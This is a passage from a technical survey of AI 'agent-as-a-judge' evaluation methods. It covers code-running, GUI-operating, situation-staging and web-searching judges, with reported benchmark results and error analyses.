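The team trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 26,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs cover mathematics, programming, instruction following, general helpfulness and safety. Training used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each example and the better-rewarded attempts become more likely. The reward for one attempt is

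$$R = R_c \times \left(0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\right)$$

$R_c$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. $R_t$ is 1 if the judge ran code at most three times and without errors. $R_f$ is 1 if the output has the required format. On safety and helpfulness examples, $R_f$ is 1 only if the judge also used no code, which discourages pointless calls. The term $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when both conditions in the bracket after it hold and 0 otherwise. The total reward is therefore 0 for a wrong verdict, 0.1 for a right verdict that fails either condition, and 1 for a right verdict that meets both.

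The model makes eight attempts per example, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If two attempts earn 1, two earn 0.1 for a right verdict with faulty code, and four earn 0, the average is 0.275, so training makes even the attempts that earned 0.1 less likely. The team leaves out groups in which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong. It also excludes the code's output from what the model learns to predict, because the model might otherwise memorize results.

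The judge has two versions. For TIR-Judge-Distill, the model first learns to imitate about 10,000 successful judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash and is then trained with reinforcement learning. TIR-Judge-Zero has no teacher. After a first round of reinforcement learning, it makes four attempts per example, and the team keeps one correct attempt without errors, preferring short ones with few tool calls. The original model learns to imitate the kept attempts and then goes through reinforcement learning again, and the cycle repeats.

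The table gives the judge's average accuracy at picking the better of two answers on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of reasoning, programming and instruction-following questions.

| | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, text only | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3 with code, no extra training | 60.8% | 65.7% |
| TIR-Judge-Distill | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero | 76.3% | 75.7% |

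Being able to run code made almost no difference to the untrained models, except that it lowered the larger one's accuracy from 61.1% to 56.7% when it scored single answers. The gains after training are large, but part of them may come from practice at judging rather than from running code. Xu and colleagues therefore trained another version on the same data with code execution turned off. The version with code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, and the text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety.

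Larger models may need less help. Without any of this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 74.8% to 78.0% on the same benchmark when it got a code tool, but it did slightly worse with the tool on several other benchmarks.

### Checks written by agents and fixed test suites

A fixed test suite removes the need to decide what to run. Each SWE-bench task comes with tests that fail before the repair and should pass after it, and usually with tests that already pass and should keep passing. All patches for a task run against the same tests, so results are easy to compare and repeat.

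The tests can miss a lot, though. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed for their own fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu ran the full test suites on patches from three coding agents in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had screened for bad tasks. Of the patches that had counted as correct, 7.8% failed. In generated tests like the SymPy one, 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' fix. Some differences are harmless, so the team examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them to be certainly wrong. They estimated that about 11% of all the patches that passed the benchmark were incorrect.

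METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared SWE-bench's tests with the judgment of project maintainers in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them, and decided whether they would accept each one. To account for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, the share of already merged human patches that the maintainers accepted. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, and maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed.

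Some of those patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. Others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which ordinary tests don't measure. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could respond to the review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

METR found few cases where the tests rejected good patches. In a small sample of patches that failed the tests, maintainers would have accepted a patch for only 1 of 27 issues. Wrong rejections are a bigger problem in other suites. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew that advice after an audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and estimates that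 about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject working code because they demand details that the task never mentions, while others cover too little and accept incomplete work.

The audit also used agents that could run the tests and inspect the files. They were worse than engineers at noticing gaps in test coverage. Engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

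A faulty test suite doesn't always change which agent scores highest. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking of 19 agents almost the same. A stable ranking is still little help to someone who needs to know whether a particular piece of work is correct.

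Agents that write their own checks have a different weakness, which is that they often reject valid solutions. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environment for each of 222 tasks and asked for a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. They then tested the programs on a total of 4,993 hidden solutions. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepted 67.4% of valid ones. Programs that had to inspect the final state of an environment did worst, accepting 27.7% of valid solutions on average across the models.

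In the records that the team analyzed in detail, 88% to 96% of each model's false fails came from programs that rejected everything. A single unnecessary condition is often enough to make a program reject everything.

An agent judge has an advantage over these programs because it sees the work before it writes its checks, so it can adapt if the work takes an unexpected route. VerifierBench is therefore better evidence of how badly checks written in advance can go wrong than of how often an agent judge would reject good work. A fixed suite makes its mistakes consistently, though, so people can find and repair them once for everyone, while someone has to review an agent's checks for every case.

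### How execution can mislead

A check may test the wrong thing. In one of Yin and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to submit a credit card application and was allowed to look up the customer's past disputes. GPT-6 Astra wrote a check with a list of permitted tools but left out the one for looking up disputes. The check therefore treated this harmless lookup as an unauthorized change and rejected all nine valid solutions. In another task, checks used keywords to recognize three office items but found only two because the keyword list had no entry for headphones.

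Models test their checks, but often with solutions that rest on the same assumptions as the checks. For example, a model that assumes a repair belongs in one file might write a check that allows changes only there, then test it on a repair in that file. Some of the faulty checks had never accepted a complete solution before the model submitted them. Yin and colleagues recommend varying a detail of the solution that the task leaves open, such as the location of the repair, and confirming that the check still passes.

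*ExecCritic* (2026) tries to prevent such assumptions at the start. Its test-writing agent has to support what it expects with evidence from the issue, the documentation or existing tests. It also lists the other readings of the issue that it rejected and the details that it deliberately leaves untested.

The right test can still give the wrong result if the environment differs from the original. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, studied graders with no network access, which stops agents' code from downloading anything during the test. In one setup, the container held only the libraries that the reference solution needs. On a group of tasks where this was likely to matter, the grader rejected 6 of 15 patches that the benchmark had accepted, because those 6 used other versions of the libraries. All six passed once the team supplied those versions.

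The team chose these tasks deliberately, so 6 of 15 isn't a general rate. In a broader sample, just turning off the network could have affected 59 patches, but none of them failed. Ding and colleagues also reran 1,929 evaluations from the archive of a self-improving coding agent. Rebuilding the containers changed only 16 verdicts (0.83%), and the same version of the agent still ranked first.

Results can also vary between runs in the same environment because of timing, random numbers or files left by an earlier test. In Ding and colleagues' study, one Python patch passed a single run and failed all the others. Tests written by agents may be especially prone to this. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) analyzed tests in open-source projects and flagged agents' tests as possibly unstable about 1.4 times as often as people's. The agents' tests relied more on random values and on reading and writing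 files. The flags are based on patterns in the code and don't prove that a test is unstable.

Running a check several times from the same clean state can reveal this kind of instability. Ding and colleagues ran each check three times in fresh containers. Repetition won't reveal a mistake that occurs in every run, such as one caused by a missing library.

Finally, a check can change the state it is meant to inspect. Suppose an agent had to save a chart in the results folder but wrote the script without running it. A judge runs the script to see whether it works, and the script saves the chart. If the judge then checks the folder, it finds the chart and wrongly passes the work. Running the script before inspecting the folder could also overwrite or delete a good file.

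The judge can avoid this by reading the files before running anything and by running programs only in a separate copy. Sun and colleagues have their judge write checks that can perform only permitted reads on a live machine. Where possible, the judge also consults a record of the state before the task, since the final state alone can't show, for example, whether the agent deleted something it should have kept.

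Copying the workspace doesn't help with outside services, because a program that sends an email will send it again if the judge reruns it. *Claw-Eval* instead gets its evidence from the services' own logs, which record the requests that arrived.

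## Operating the finished software and staging situations for the agent

Many requirements concern what happens when someone uses a program. For example, an online shop's cart total should change when a customer adds an item. A judge can check part of this with commands and database queries, but it can miss a button that does nothing when clicked. Some agent judges therefore operate the finished application through its graphical interface, as a person would. Others enter the environment where the agent under test is running and set up situations to see how it behaves.

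### From a feature list to mouse clicks

*You Don't Know Until You Click* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes RealDevWorld, which combines RealDevBench, a set of 194 software projects, with a testing agent called AppEvalPilot. Each project has a short description, a list of features and sometimes materials such as images or data. One project is a page that collects a person's social media links, with features that include filtering the links by category and switching between light and dark modes.

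AppEvalPilot first prompts a language model to turn the description and features into 15 to 20 test cases that check whether each feature appears and whether it works. For the link page, one case might be "click the theme button and check that the page changes from light to dark".

The judge then opens the application and receives a screenshot and the accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons, fields and text on the screen. It writes short Python scripts that click, scroll and type, and looks at the screen after each one. To test the theme button, it would click it and compare the page before and after.

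Finally, it reports "pass", "fail" or "uncertain" for each test case, along with its evidence. The application's score is the share of cases that pass, so "uncertain" counts the same as "fail".

### Agreement with human testers

Bian and colleagues tested the judge on 49 applications built by Lovable, a commercial AI app builder. Three professional testers carried out each of the judge's test cases by hand, and a senior tester reviewed their results. AppEvalPilot's agreement rate was 92%, compared with 76% for Browser-Use, a general-purpose browser agent. It took 9 minutes and $0.26 per application, while Browser-Use took 13.5 minutes and $1.13. (The paper's conclusion gives an accuracy of "up to 87%" without explaining the difference.)

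The human testers passed 65% of the test cases and AppEvalPilot passed 74%. That gap is about as large as the judge's error rate, so nearly all of its errors were probably false passes. In one reported failure, the judge counted three songs in a playlist but still accepted it as having 10 to 15. In another, it accepted a travel blog's map because it was visible, although the requirement implied that the map should also work. The judge's instructions may add to the problem by letting it assume that similar links work once it has tested one.

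The judge wrote these test cases itself, so the 92% doesn't show whether they covered the right things. A second comparison is better evidence of coverage, because the human testers designed their own tests for every feature and marked each feature as passed or failed. AppEvalPilot's feature scores had a correlation of 0.85 with theirs, compared with 0.58 for Browser-Use.

### When the judge can't find the button

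If a judge clicks through to the right result, the feature works, but if it doesn't get there, either the feature may be broken or the judge may have clicked the wrong thing. AppEvalPilot's instructions don't allow for the judge's own mistakes. They tell it to "trust your operations completely" and to treat a missing result as a missing function. In one case, the judge failed a gallery of research papers because clicking a title didn't open the details page, even though the page was available through a "read more" link.

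Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DiagEval*, found that such errors can be very common. The team, which overlaps with the one behind AppEvalPilot, ran the judge on 429 new test cases from RealDevBench. Human testers had passed 338 and failed 91. The table shows the results with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge's model. Some counts are calculated from the published figures.

| | False fails (of 338) | False passes (of 91) | Agreement rate |
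|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything without looking | 0 | 91 | 78.8% |
| AppEvalPilot | 132 | 18 | 65.0% |
| AppEvalPilot with DiagEval | 50 | 29 | 81.6% |

AppEvalPilot did worse than a judge that passes everything, and switching to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 raised its agreement only to 69.9%. The two studies used different applications and models, so it's unclear why the judge did so much better in the first one.

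DiagEval starts after a judge has marked a test case as failed. A language model reads the record of the attempt, picks a step to restart from and guesses what went wrong. The judge then tries another route to the same goal if it may have clicked the wrong element, scrolls or opens menus if something may have been hidden, or repeats the action if the application may have had a temporary glitch. One verified success changes the verdict to "pass", while repeated failures are stronger evidence that the software has a real defect.

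In one example, the judge had to upvote a post in a particular subreddit, a section of a discussion site. It failed on the homepage, both on the first attempt and on an ordinary retry. DiagEval then directed it to look elsewhere, where it found the button and saw the count rise from 1,500 to 1,501. Over two rounds, DiagEval corrected 62% of the false fails on RealDevBench, compared with 46% for ordinary retries. It also added 11 false passes and raised the cost from $0.11 to $0.23 per case.

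Judges that read the code instead of operating the software make different mistakes. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 502 checks of web pages. UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate screens, clicked through the pages, while GPT-4.1 read only their code. Both were right 75.1% of the time. GPT-4.1 had lower precision (72.1% against 82.4%) because it often accepted code that looked relevant but didn't work. UI-TARS had lower recall (70.3% against 90.0%) because it rejected working features that it had failed to operate.

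Agents can also mistake a defect in the software for their own error. *GUITestScape* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look for defects, found that they sometimes left real defects unreported for this reason. A judge that is quicker to attribute a failure to its own clicks may therefore miss more defects.

Some problems come from what the judge sees. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traced 88 of 335 failures in screen-operating agents to evidence that was missing, out of date or not tied to the live screen. One agent gave up looking for a table column it could have reached by scrolling sideways. These agents were doing tasks rather than judging, but a judge with the same tools could make the same mistake.

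Timing is also hard. *GUITester* (2026) describes agents that reported a page as defective when it took six or seven seconds to load. Waiting longer would avoid this, but the agents could then miss glitches that last only milliseconds. In fast games, the screen may change before the judge acts on what it saw, as happened when AppEvalPilot tested a space shooter.

### Judges inside newer benchmarks

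*Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that clicks through websites to help coding agents repair their work. A coding agent gets a deliberately vague request for a website, such as a shop with a product list and a cart. It builds a first version, and a judge running on GPT-5.4 tests it in a browser against detailed requirements that the coding agent never sees. Another model turns the failures into feedback from an imagined user, and the coding agent tries again, for up to three rounds. The benchmark has 50 websites and 784 test tasks, with 2,402 expected outcomes in total.

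The judge follows the dependencies between the tasks. If the cart doesn't exist, for example, the judge doesn't test whether it rejects an invalid quantity. Skipping such tests reduced the tokens used for judging by about 18% to 26% across four coding models. It also kept the feedback focused on the original faults, and the agents fixed a larger share of the problems they were told about.

To check the judge, people operated the finished websites and gave 3,576 verdicts on single outcomes, with one person per verdict. The judge's agreement rate was 93.35%, its precision 97.37% and its recall 95.68%. These figures also reveal how many outcomes the people passed. Let $h$ be that share, $a$ the agreement rate, $P$ precision and $R$ recall. False fails make up $(1-R)h$ of all verdicts and false passes $(R/P - R)h$. Together they are all the errors, so

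$$h = \frac{1-a}{(1-R) + (R/P - R)} = \frac{0.0665}{0.0432 + 0.0258} \approx 0.96$$

People therefore passed about 96% of the outcomes, and a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them more often than this one did. The judge caught only about a third of the roughly 130 outcomes that people failed. In a repair loop, the coding agent receives no feedback on the faults that the judge misses.

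Given eight rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 eventually passed every test on every website. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that all the tasks are achievable, but the judge may have overlooked faults in some of the work it passed.

*Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge less freedom. In the benchmark, listed in the ICML program as *VisionWebDev*, agents must build 193 websites from pictures of the pages and, for the harder tasks, written requirements. Experts draft the tests, Claude Code fills in the details and people review the result. Each functional test specifies an objective, the actions the judge should take and the conditions for passing. An instruction like "Test the login function" would be too loose, because the judge might explore unrelated pages or test something different each time.

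The judge for these tests runs on GLM-4.6V. People examined 250 of its verdicts and agreed with 218 (87.2%). A second judge compares each page's appearance with the original picture, part by part. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with people's scores, compared with a correlation of 0.78 between different people's scores.

### Staging a situation

Some properties of an agent show only in certain situations. A game character may be meant to stand up for itself when insulted, but if nobody insults it, even a complete record of its behavior won't show whether it would. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the game company KRAFTON built a judge that creates such situations and tested it in a simulated household of five family members.

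For each requirement, the judge plays one family member and the agents under test play the others. One requirement might be that a character who agrees to a small household request also carries it out.

1. **Inspect.** The judge uses read-only tools to find out who is nearby, how they are related and what has just happened.
2. **Plan.** It chooses a target and a situation, such as asking for a coffee, and decides what would count as a pass or a fail.
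3. **Act.** It walks up to the character and asks. It can only talk and act as the other characters do, and cannot change the world directly or force a response.
4. **Collect the response.** It records the reply and what the character does over the following turns.
5. **Decide.** It answers "pass", "fail" or "insufficient evidence". If the evidence is still too weak, it can try another situation until the session runs out of time.

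A character that says yes and then wanders off fails. A character that refuses can pass if it gives a reason.

### Comparison with judging from logs

Ryu and colleagues compared this judge with two others that worked from logs of sessions without staged situations. One was a text-only judge that read the log, and the other was an agent that could search the log and reread events. All three used GPT-5.4-mini and the same rules for reaching a verdict. They graded 32 requirements on three types of character, from one that acted at random to one with memory and plans, with three runs of each.

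| | Text-only judge, log | Agent judge, log | Judge in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached "pass" or "fail" | 56% | 54% | 92% |
| Agreement with human labels | 33% | 40% | 70% |
| Agreement on conflicts | 17% | 17% | 96% |
| Agreement on memory | 0% | 14% | 33% |
| Passes recognized (of 114) | 73 | 58 | 93 |
| Failures recognized (of 144) | 12 | 46 | 87 |

Gains were largest for conflicts, which rarely arose on their own. Memory remained difficult to judge because a judge has to find the earlier event and decide whether the character should still remember it, and staging a new conversation helps little with that.

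"Insufficient evidence" counts as an error in the agreement figures. Dividing a judge's agreement by the share of cases it decided roughly estimates how often its decisions were right. This gives about 76% for the judge in the simulation, 74% for the agent judge with the log and 59% for the text-only judge. The judge in the simulation was therefore hardly more accurate than the agent judge with the log when each reached a verdict, but it reached one far more often.

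The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the judges that used logs. If nobody in the log insults anyone, "insufficient evidence" is the right answer about that log, but that answer still counts against the judge. The paper doesn't explain how people produced the reference labels, so it's hard to tell what evidence they had in those cases.

### Behavior that the judge provoked

A judge can give away the answer when it stages a situation. Suppose the requirement is that a parent respond sensibly when a child does something dangerous. If the judge tells the child that a knife is dangerous, it has already done what the parent should do. Ryu and colleagues therefore use another model call to review each planned move before the judge makes it. The reviewer would reject this warning but let the judge tell the parent that the child is reaching for the knife. It also rejects hypothetical questions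 such as "what would you do?" when the judge could create the real situation.

The judge's own words and actions never count as evidence for a pass. Requiring the target to act as well as talk also helps, because the judge is less likely to prompt an action by accident than a polite reply. The paper doesn't measure how many leading situations remain despite these safeguards.

Even a well-designed situation shows only how a character responds to that situation. A judge that insults every character can find out which ones respond badly, but not how often players will see those responses in an ordinary game.

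Clicking through an application, like running its code, can change its state, so an item that one test puts in the cart will still be there for the next. He et al. give their judge a history of the earlier steps so that it can account for these changes. They also test different parts of a website in separate sequences, so that an early failure is less likely to spoil later results.

### Repeat runs and long sessions

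Verdicts from interactive evaluation can change from one run to the next. When Hong and colleagues reran AppEvalPilot on the 132 cases it had wrongly marked as failures, 33% of them passed. A conversation is even harder to repeat, since each side's next move depends on the other's last one.

Prescribed steps reduce this variation. When He and colleagues tried a different model as their functional judge, the average score across three coding models changed only from 31.4 to 31.7, and the ranking of the three stayed the same. That is reassuring for a benchmark, but the two judges could still have disagreed about many individual tests. Wang and colleagues ran each website task only once per coding agent to limit costs, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

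The sessions can be long. The judge in *Asuka-Bench* may take up to 100 steps in the browser for a single test. Ryu and colleagues' judge needed about 21 minutes to grade all 32 requirements for one type of character, even though it graded them in parallel. A game designer would need about an hour to try one situation for each requirement.

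## Checking claims against documentation and web sources

To check some claims, like the dosage in a medical report, a judge needs sources outside the workspace, such as manuals, scientific papers and web pages. CodeVisionary can search the web, but finding and reading sources is the main work of the judges described here.

### From a claim to a recorded passage

Suppose the agent that converts `sales.csv` loads the file with `tablekit`, an invented library:

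```python
rows = tablekit.load("sales.csv", skip_errors=True)
```

The agent tells the user that this line skips any row the library can't parse. An agent judge could check the claim in four steps.

1. Extract the claim. The judge restates it so that a source can confirm or contradict it: "In the installed version of `tablekit`, `load` has an option `skip_errors` that skips unreadable rows." The version matters, so the judge looks it up in the workspace and finds 3.1.
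2. Find a source. The judge opens the official documentation for version 3.1. A tutorial or forum post would be weaker evidence because it might describe an older version.
3. Decide whether the source supports the claim. The page on `load` doesn't mention `skip_errors`. Reference pages can be incomplete, so the judge also opens the release notes, which list `skip_errors` among the options removed in version 3.0 and name a replacement. This contradicts the claim.
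4. Record the passage. The judge saves that line of the release notes with its address, the version and the date, and returns "unsatisfied". A person can then confirm the verdict without repeating the search.

The same passage would mislead the judge into failing good code if the workspace contained version 2.8, where the option still worked. Documentation that is too old causes the opposite error, and the judge passes code that no longer works.

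If the judge can run a line of code, that is usually quicker than reading the documentation. Documentation is more useful when the code needs a paid account or special hardware, or when the library ignores options it doesn't recognize, because the line then runs without an error even though the option has no effect.

Sources often support only part of a claim, or don't settle it. The checking prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, therefore offers four verdicts: "supported", "partial", "contradicted" and "insufficient material". The judge must cite the passages behind every verdict except "insufficient material". A page that fails to load doesn't count as a contradiction, and neither does a result measured under different conditions.

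In a long report, even matching a claim to its source is difficult, because writers don't repeat a citation in every sentence. *DEER* (2025) traces a claim without a link back to a source cited earlier in the report. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) more simply applies a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have none. This can attach a source to a sentence that the writer never meant it to support.

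### A separate judge for every task

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) is a benchmark for agents that search the web and write answers with links. A team from Ohio State University and Amazon wrote its 130 tasks. One task is to find information about Nobel Prize winners from 2004 to 2024, and another is to find a set of furniture within a budget. In a sample of 30 tasks, people needed an average of 18 minutes and 110 web pages per task.

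A fixed answer key wouldn't work because some answers change over time, such as product prices or the hotel rooms available on a certain date. But the team knew in advance what a good answer to each task had to contain, and built a separate judge for each task. Each judge is a Python script that uses two tools, both running on OpenAI's o4-mini.

- The Extractor copies details such as names, prices and links out of the answer. If the answer lacks something, the Extractor leaves that field empty. It may not guess a link.
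- The Verifier decides one small question at a time. Some questions need only logic or simple facts, such as whether two names match. For others, the Verifier gets the text and a screenshot of a page that the agent cited, and decides whether the page supports the statement.

The script sets the checks in advance. A few use fixed answers or services such as Google Maps, but most rely on the pages the agent cited, and the judge doesn't search for better ones.

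### The tree of checks

Each script arranges its checks in a tree. The tree for the furniture task has a branch for the budget and one for each of five pieces of furniture, and these branches divide into yes-or-no questions. The average tree has 50 nodes, including 34 yes-or-no questions, and the largest has 603 nodes.

A critical node is a condition the answer must meet, and if the node fails, its parent scores 0. The budget is critical, but the five pieces of furniture are non-critical, so the agent can earn partial credit for finding some of them. The team can also mark a node as sequential if each of its children depends on the one before. For example, if an agent must find a paper and then its first author's email address, there's no point checking the address when the paper is wrong.

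When every critical child of a node passes, the node's score $s$ is the average of the scores $n_1, \dots, n_k$ of its non-critical children:

$$s = \frac{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_k}{k}$$

A node scores 0 if any critical child scores less than 1. If all its children are critical and all pass, it scores 1.

An agent that stays within the budget and finds three of the five pieces scores 3/5 = 0.6. An agent that finds all five but exceeds the budget scores 0. Every condition in the wardrobe's branch is critical, so a wardrobe that fails even one scores 0. The team reasoned that an item meeting only some of the criteria is usually no use to the person who asked for it.

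By default, the script skips checks that a critical failure has made irrelevant, as well as the later steps of a sequence after an earlier one fails. This saves time and money. Skipping checks after a critical failure can't change the parent's score, which is already 0. But skipped checks make the judge's report less informative, because the agent's developers may learn of one fault and not the others.

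The tree also separates correctness (whether the answer meets the task's requirements) from attribution (whether the cited pages support what it says). In one answer, OpenAI's Operator gave birthplaces for Nobel Prize winners without links. Such an answer fails on attribution even if every birthplace is right, because the team makes the attribution check critical wherever it's reasonable to expect a source. In another task, Operator found the right page about a fellowship but reported a link that differed from the real one by a few words.

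### The labor behind the judges and their agreement with people

The team spent at least 1,000 hours on the tasks and their judges, or nearly eight hours per task. For each task, one person proposed the idea, an expert refined it, and at least two others checked it by attempting it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then drafted the judge's script, fixed any runtime errors, and reviewed its work several times against a checklist. People corrected the script, first by inspecting the tree and the prompts, then by running it on answers from six agents to find cases it handled badly.

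To test the judges, the team asked an evaluator who hadn't helped build them to grade 30 answers to 15 of the tasks. The judges agreed with 95.1% of the evaluator's 720 yes-or-no decisions. A judge developer then discussed the 35 disagreements with the evaluator.

| Cause of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Mistake by the evaluator | 27 |
| Evidence in a collapsed section of the page, which the judge didn't see | 4 |
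| Mistake by the Verifier | 3 |
| Two cited sources that gave different years | 1 |

The paper doesn't count the conflicting sources as an error, which leaves 7 errors in 720 decisions and a reported correctness rate of 99.03%. This figure is probably too high, because nobody rechecked the 685 decisions on which the judge and the evaluator agreed, so any mistakes they shared went unnoticed. A developer of the judges also helped decide who was right about the rest. Still, agreement on 95.1% of decisions before any corrections is high, especially since the sample left out answers that failed completely, which would have been easy to grade.

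### TALE: three rounds of searching

The judges in *Mind2Web 2* can start from the agent's links. Without links, a judge has to decide what to search for and when it has found enough. You et al. describe TALE and OpenReward as judges that reason from the prompt by default and search when the evidence they have is weak. But the current version of the TALE paper, now titled *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025), describes a judge that always runs three rounds of searching.

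In each round, the judge writes a query, gets up to three short excerpts from a search engine and summarizes them. It then assesses whether the summary supports the answer, contradicts it or is inconclusive, and writes the next query to find what is still missing. The first query is based only on the question, so a wrong answer can't influence it. After three rounds, regardless of the evidence found, the judge returns "true" or "false" with an explanation. Badshah and colleagues leave early stopping to future work.

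In one example, a model answered that the last perfect game in Major League Baseball was Félix Hernández's in 2012. The judge found a 2023 perfect game by Domingo Germán on its first search and rejected the answer as outdated.

Badshah and colleagues measure agreement with people by Cohen's $\kappa$, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the agreement rate, and $P_e$ is the rate expected if the judge and the people each kept their own proportions of passes and fails but assigned them independently. A $\kappa$ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The invented judge used earlier to explain precision and recall agreed with the reference labels 85% of the time. It passed 25% of the requirements, and 20% had a reference label of pass, so $P_e = 0.25 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.65$ and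 $\kappa \approx 0.57$.

The table shows the results on 300 questions each from AmbigQA, which has ambiguous questions, and HotpotQA, which has questions that require facts from several sources. GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the answers.

| Cohen's κ with the human majority | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| No search, majority of ten verdicts | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| One search, excerpts only | 0.66 | 0.58 |
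| One search, with summary and reflection | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single search helped more than taking ten verdicts without one. But agreement dipped slightly at two rounds of search, which the authors attribute to off-topic queries, and declined at four, when redundant material filled the prompt. The quality of the search engine also mattered, and with another engine, Tavily, three rounds reached only 0.70 on AmbigQA. The full procedure took about 26 seconds per answer, compared with under 2 seconds without search, but cost less than half a cent.

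The judge sometimes found the right evidence but still reached the wrong verdict. The team examined 100 cases in which the judge disagreed with people. In 32%, the largest group, it reasoned incorrectly from accurate evidence. In another 23%, it misunderstood the question. When asked about the opening of a Liverpool hospital "before redevelopment", for example, it found the correct year, 1978, but still accepted an answer of 2022, when the redeveloped hospital opened. In 13%, the evidence was unclear and the judge invented a justification from memory. This may be partly because its instructions let it rely on its own knowledge when the search is inconclusive.

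The judge also grades only the final answer. One model correctly said that the tennis player Sherwood Stewart was born before Javier Frana but gave the wrong birth year for Stewart. The judge noticed the mistake but still passed the answer, which was the right grade for that question. A judge that checked each claim separately would have marked the birth year wrong.

### OpenReward: learning when to search

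In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to choose the better of two long answers. At each step, the judge chooses either to search for more evidence in Wikipedia, arXiv or the medical database PubMed, or to give its verdict. It can make only a limited number of searches.

The judge learned this by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \operatorname{sign}(R_{\text{EM}}) \cdot \lambda \cdot R_{\text{tool}}$$

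$R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the judge chose the right tool, and its weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. The judge therefore receives a reward of 1.5 for a correct verdict with the right tool, 1 for a correct verdict with the wrong tool, and 0 for a wrong verdict, whichever tool it chose.

This design affects when the judge stops searching. When Hu and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, the judge avoided searching and guessed from memory. When they rewarded tool choice even after a wrong verdict, it searched too much, because it could earn reward without judging correctly.

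To make training data, the team had a model answer each question twice, once with a relevant document and once without. They labeled the answer written with the document as the better one. The test pairs came from the same process. Accuracy on them was as follows, with guessing at 50%:

| | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no tools | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% |
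| RM-R1, trained on the same pairs, no tools | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% |
| OpenReward, 7 billion parameters | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |

OpenReward scores on average about 23 points higher than RM-R1, a text-only judge built on a model of the same size, so most of the lead probably comes from searching and from learning to use the results. But the test unusually favors searching, because the better answer is based on a document from the kind of collection that the judge can search.

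The labels are also questionable. Without tools, DeepSeek V3.1 picked the supposedly better medical answer only 33% of the time, well below chance. It may have preferred fluent but unsupported answers, or the document may not always have improved the answer. On two existing benchmarks with other kinds of questions, OpenReward averaged 78.5%. RRM-7B, a judge without search that trained on far more data, averaged 78.1%.

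### Working links that don't support the claim

A citation can link to a working page on the right topic that doesn't contain the claim. Onweller and colleagues, at the accounting firm PwC, measured how often this happens. They had 14 models write research reports, fetched every cited page, and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts attributed to it.

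For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. The share of claims that the pages supported was much lower, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. It also fell as agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's share dropped from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%, while nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

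Some of these failures may come from the checking method. The rule for assigning links to earlier sentences can pair a claim with the wrong source, and the judge counts uncertain claims as unsupported. But *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found a similar problem in answers to biomedical research questions. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. These shares depend somewhat on the judge, and with Claude Opus the share of wrong papers was 10.6%.

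A judge that checks only whether links work would miss nearly all of this. Allowing only "supported" and "unsupported" verdicts is also risky when almost half the citations are partly right, because the results then depend heavily on how strict the judge is.

### Pages that change, disagree or hide the answer
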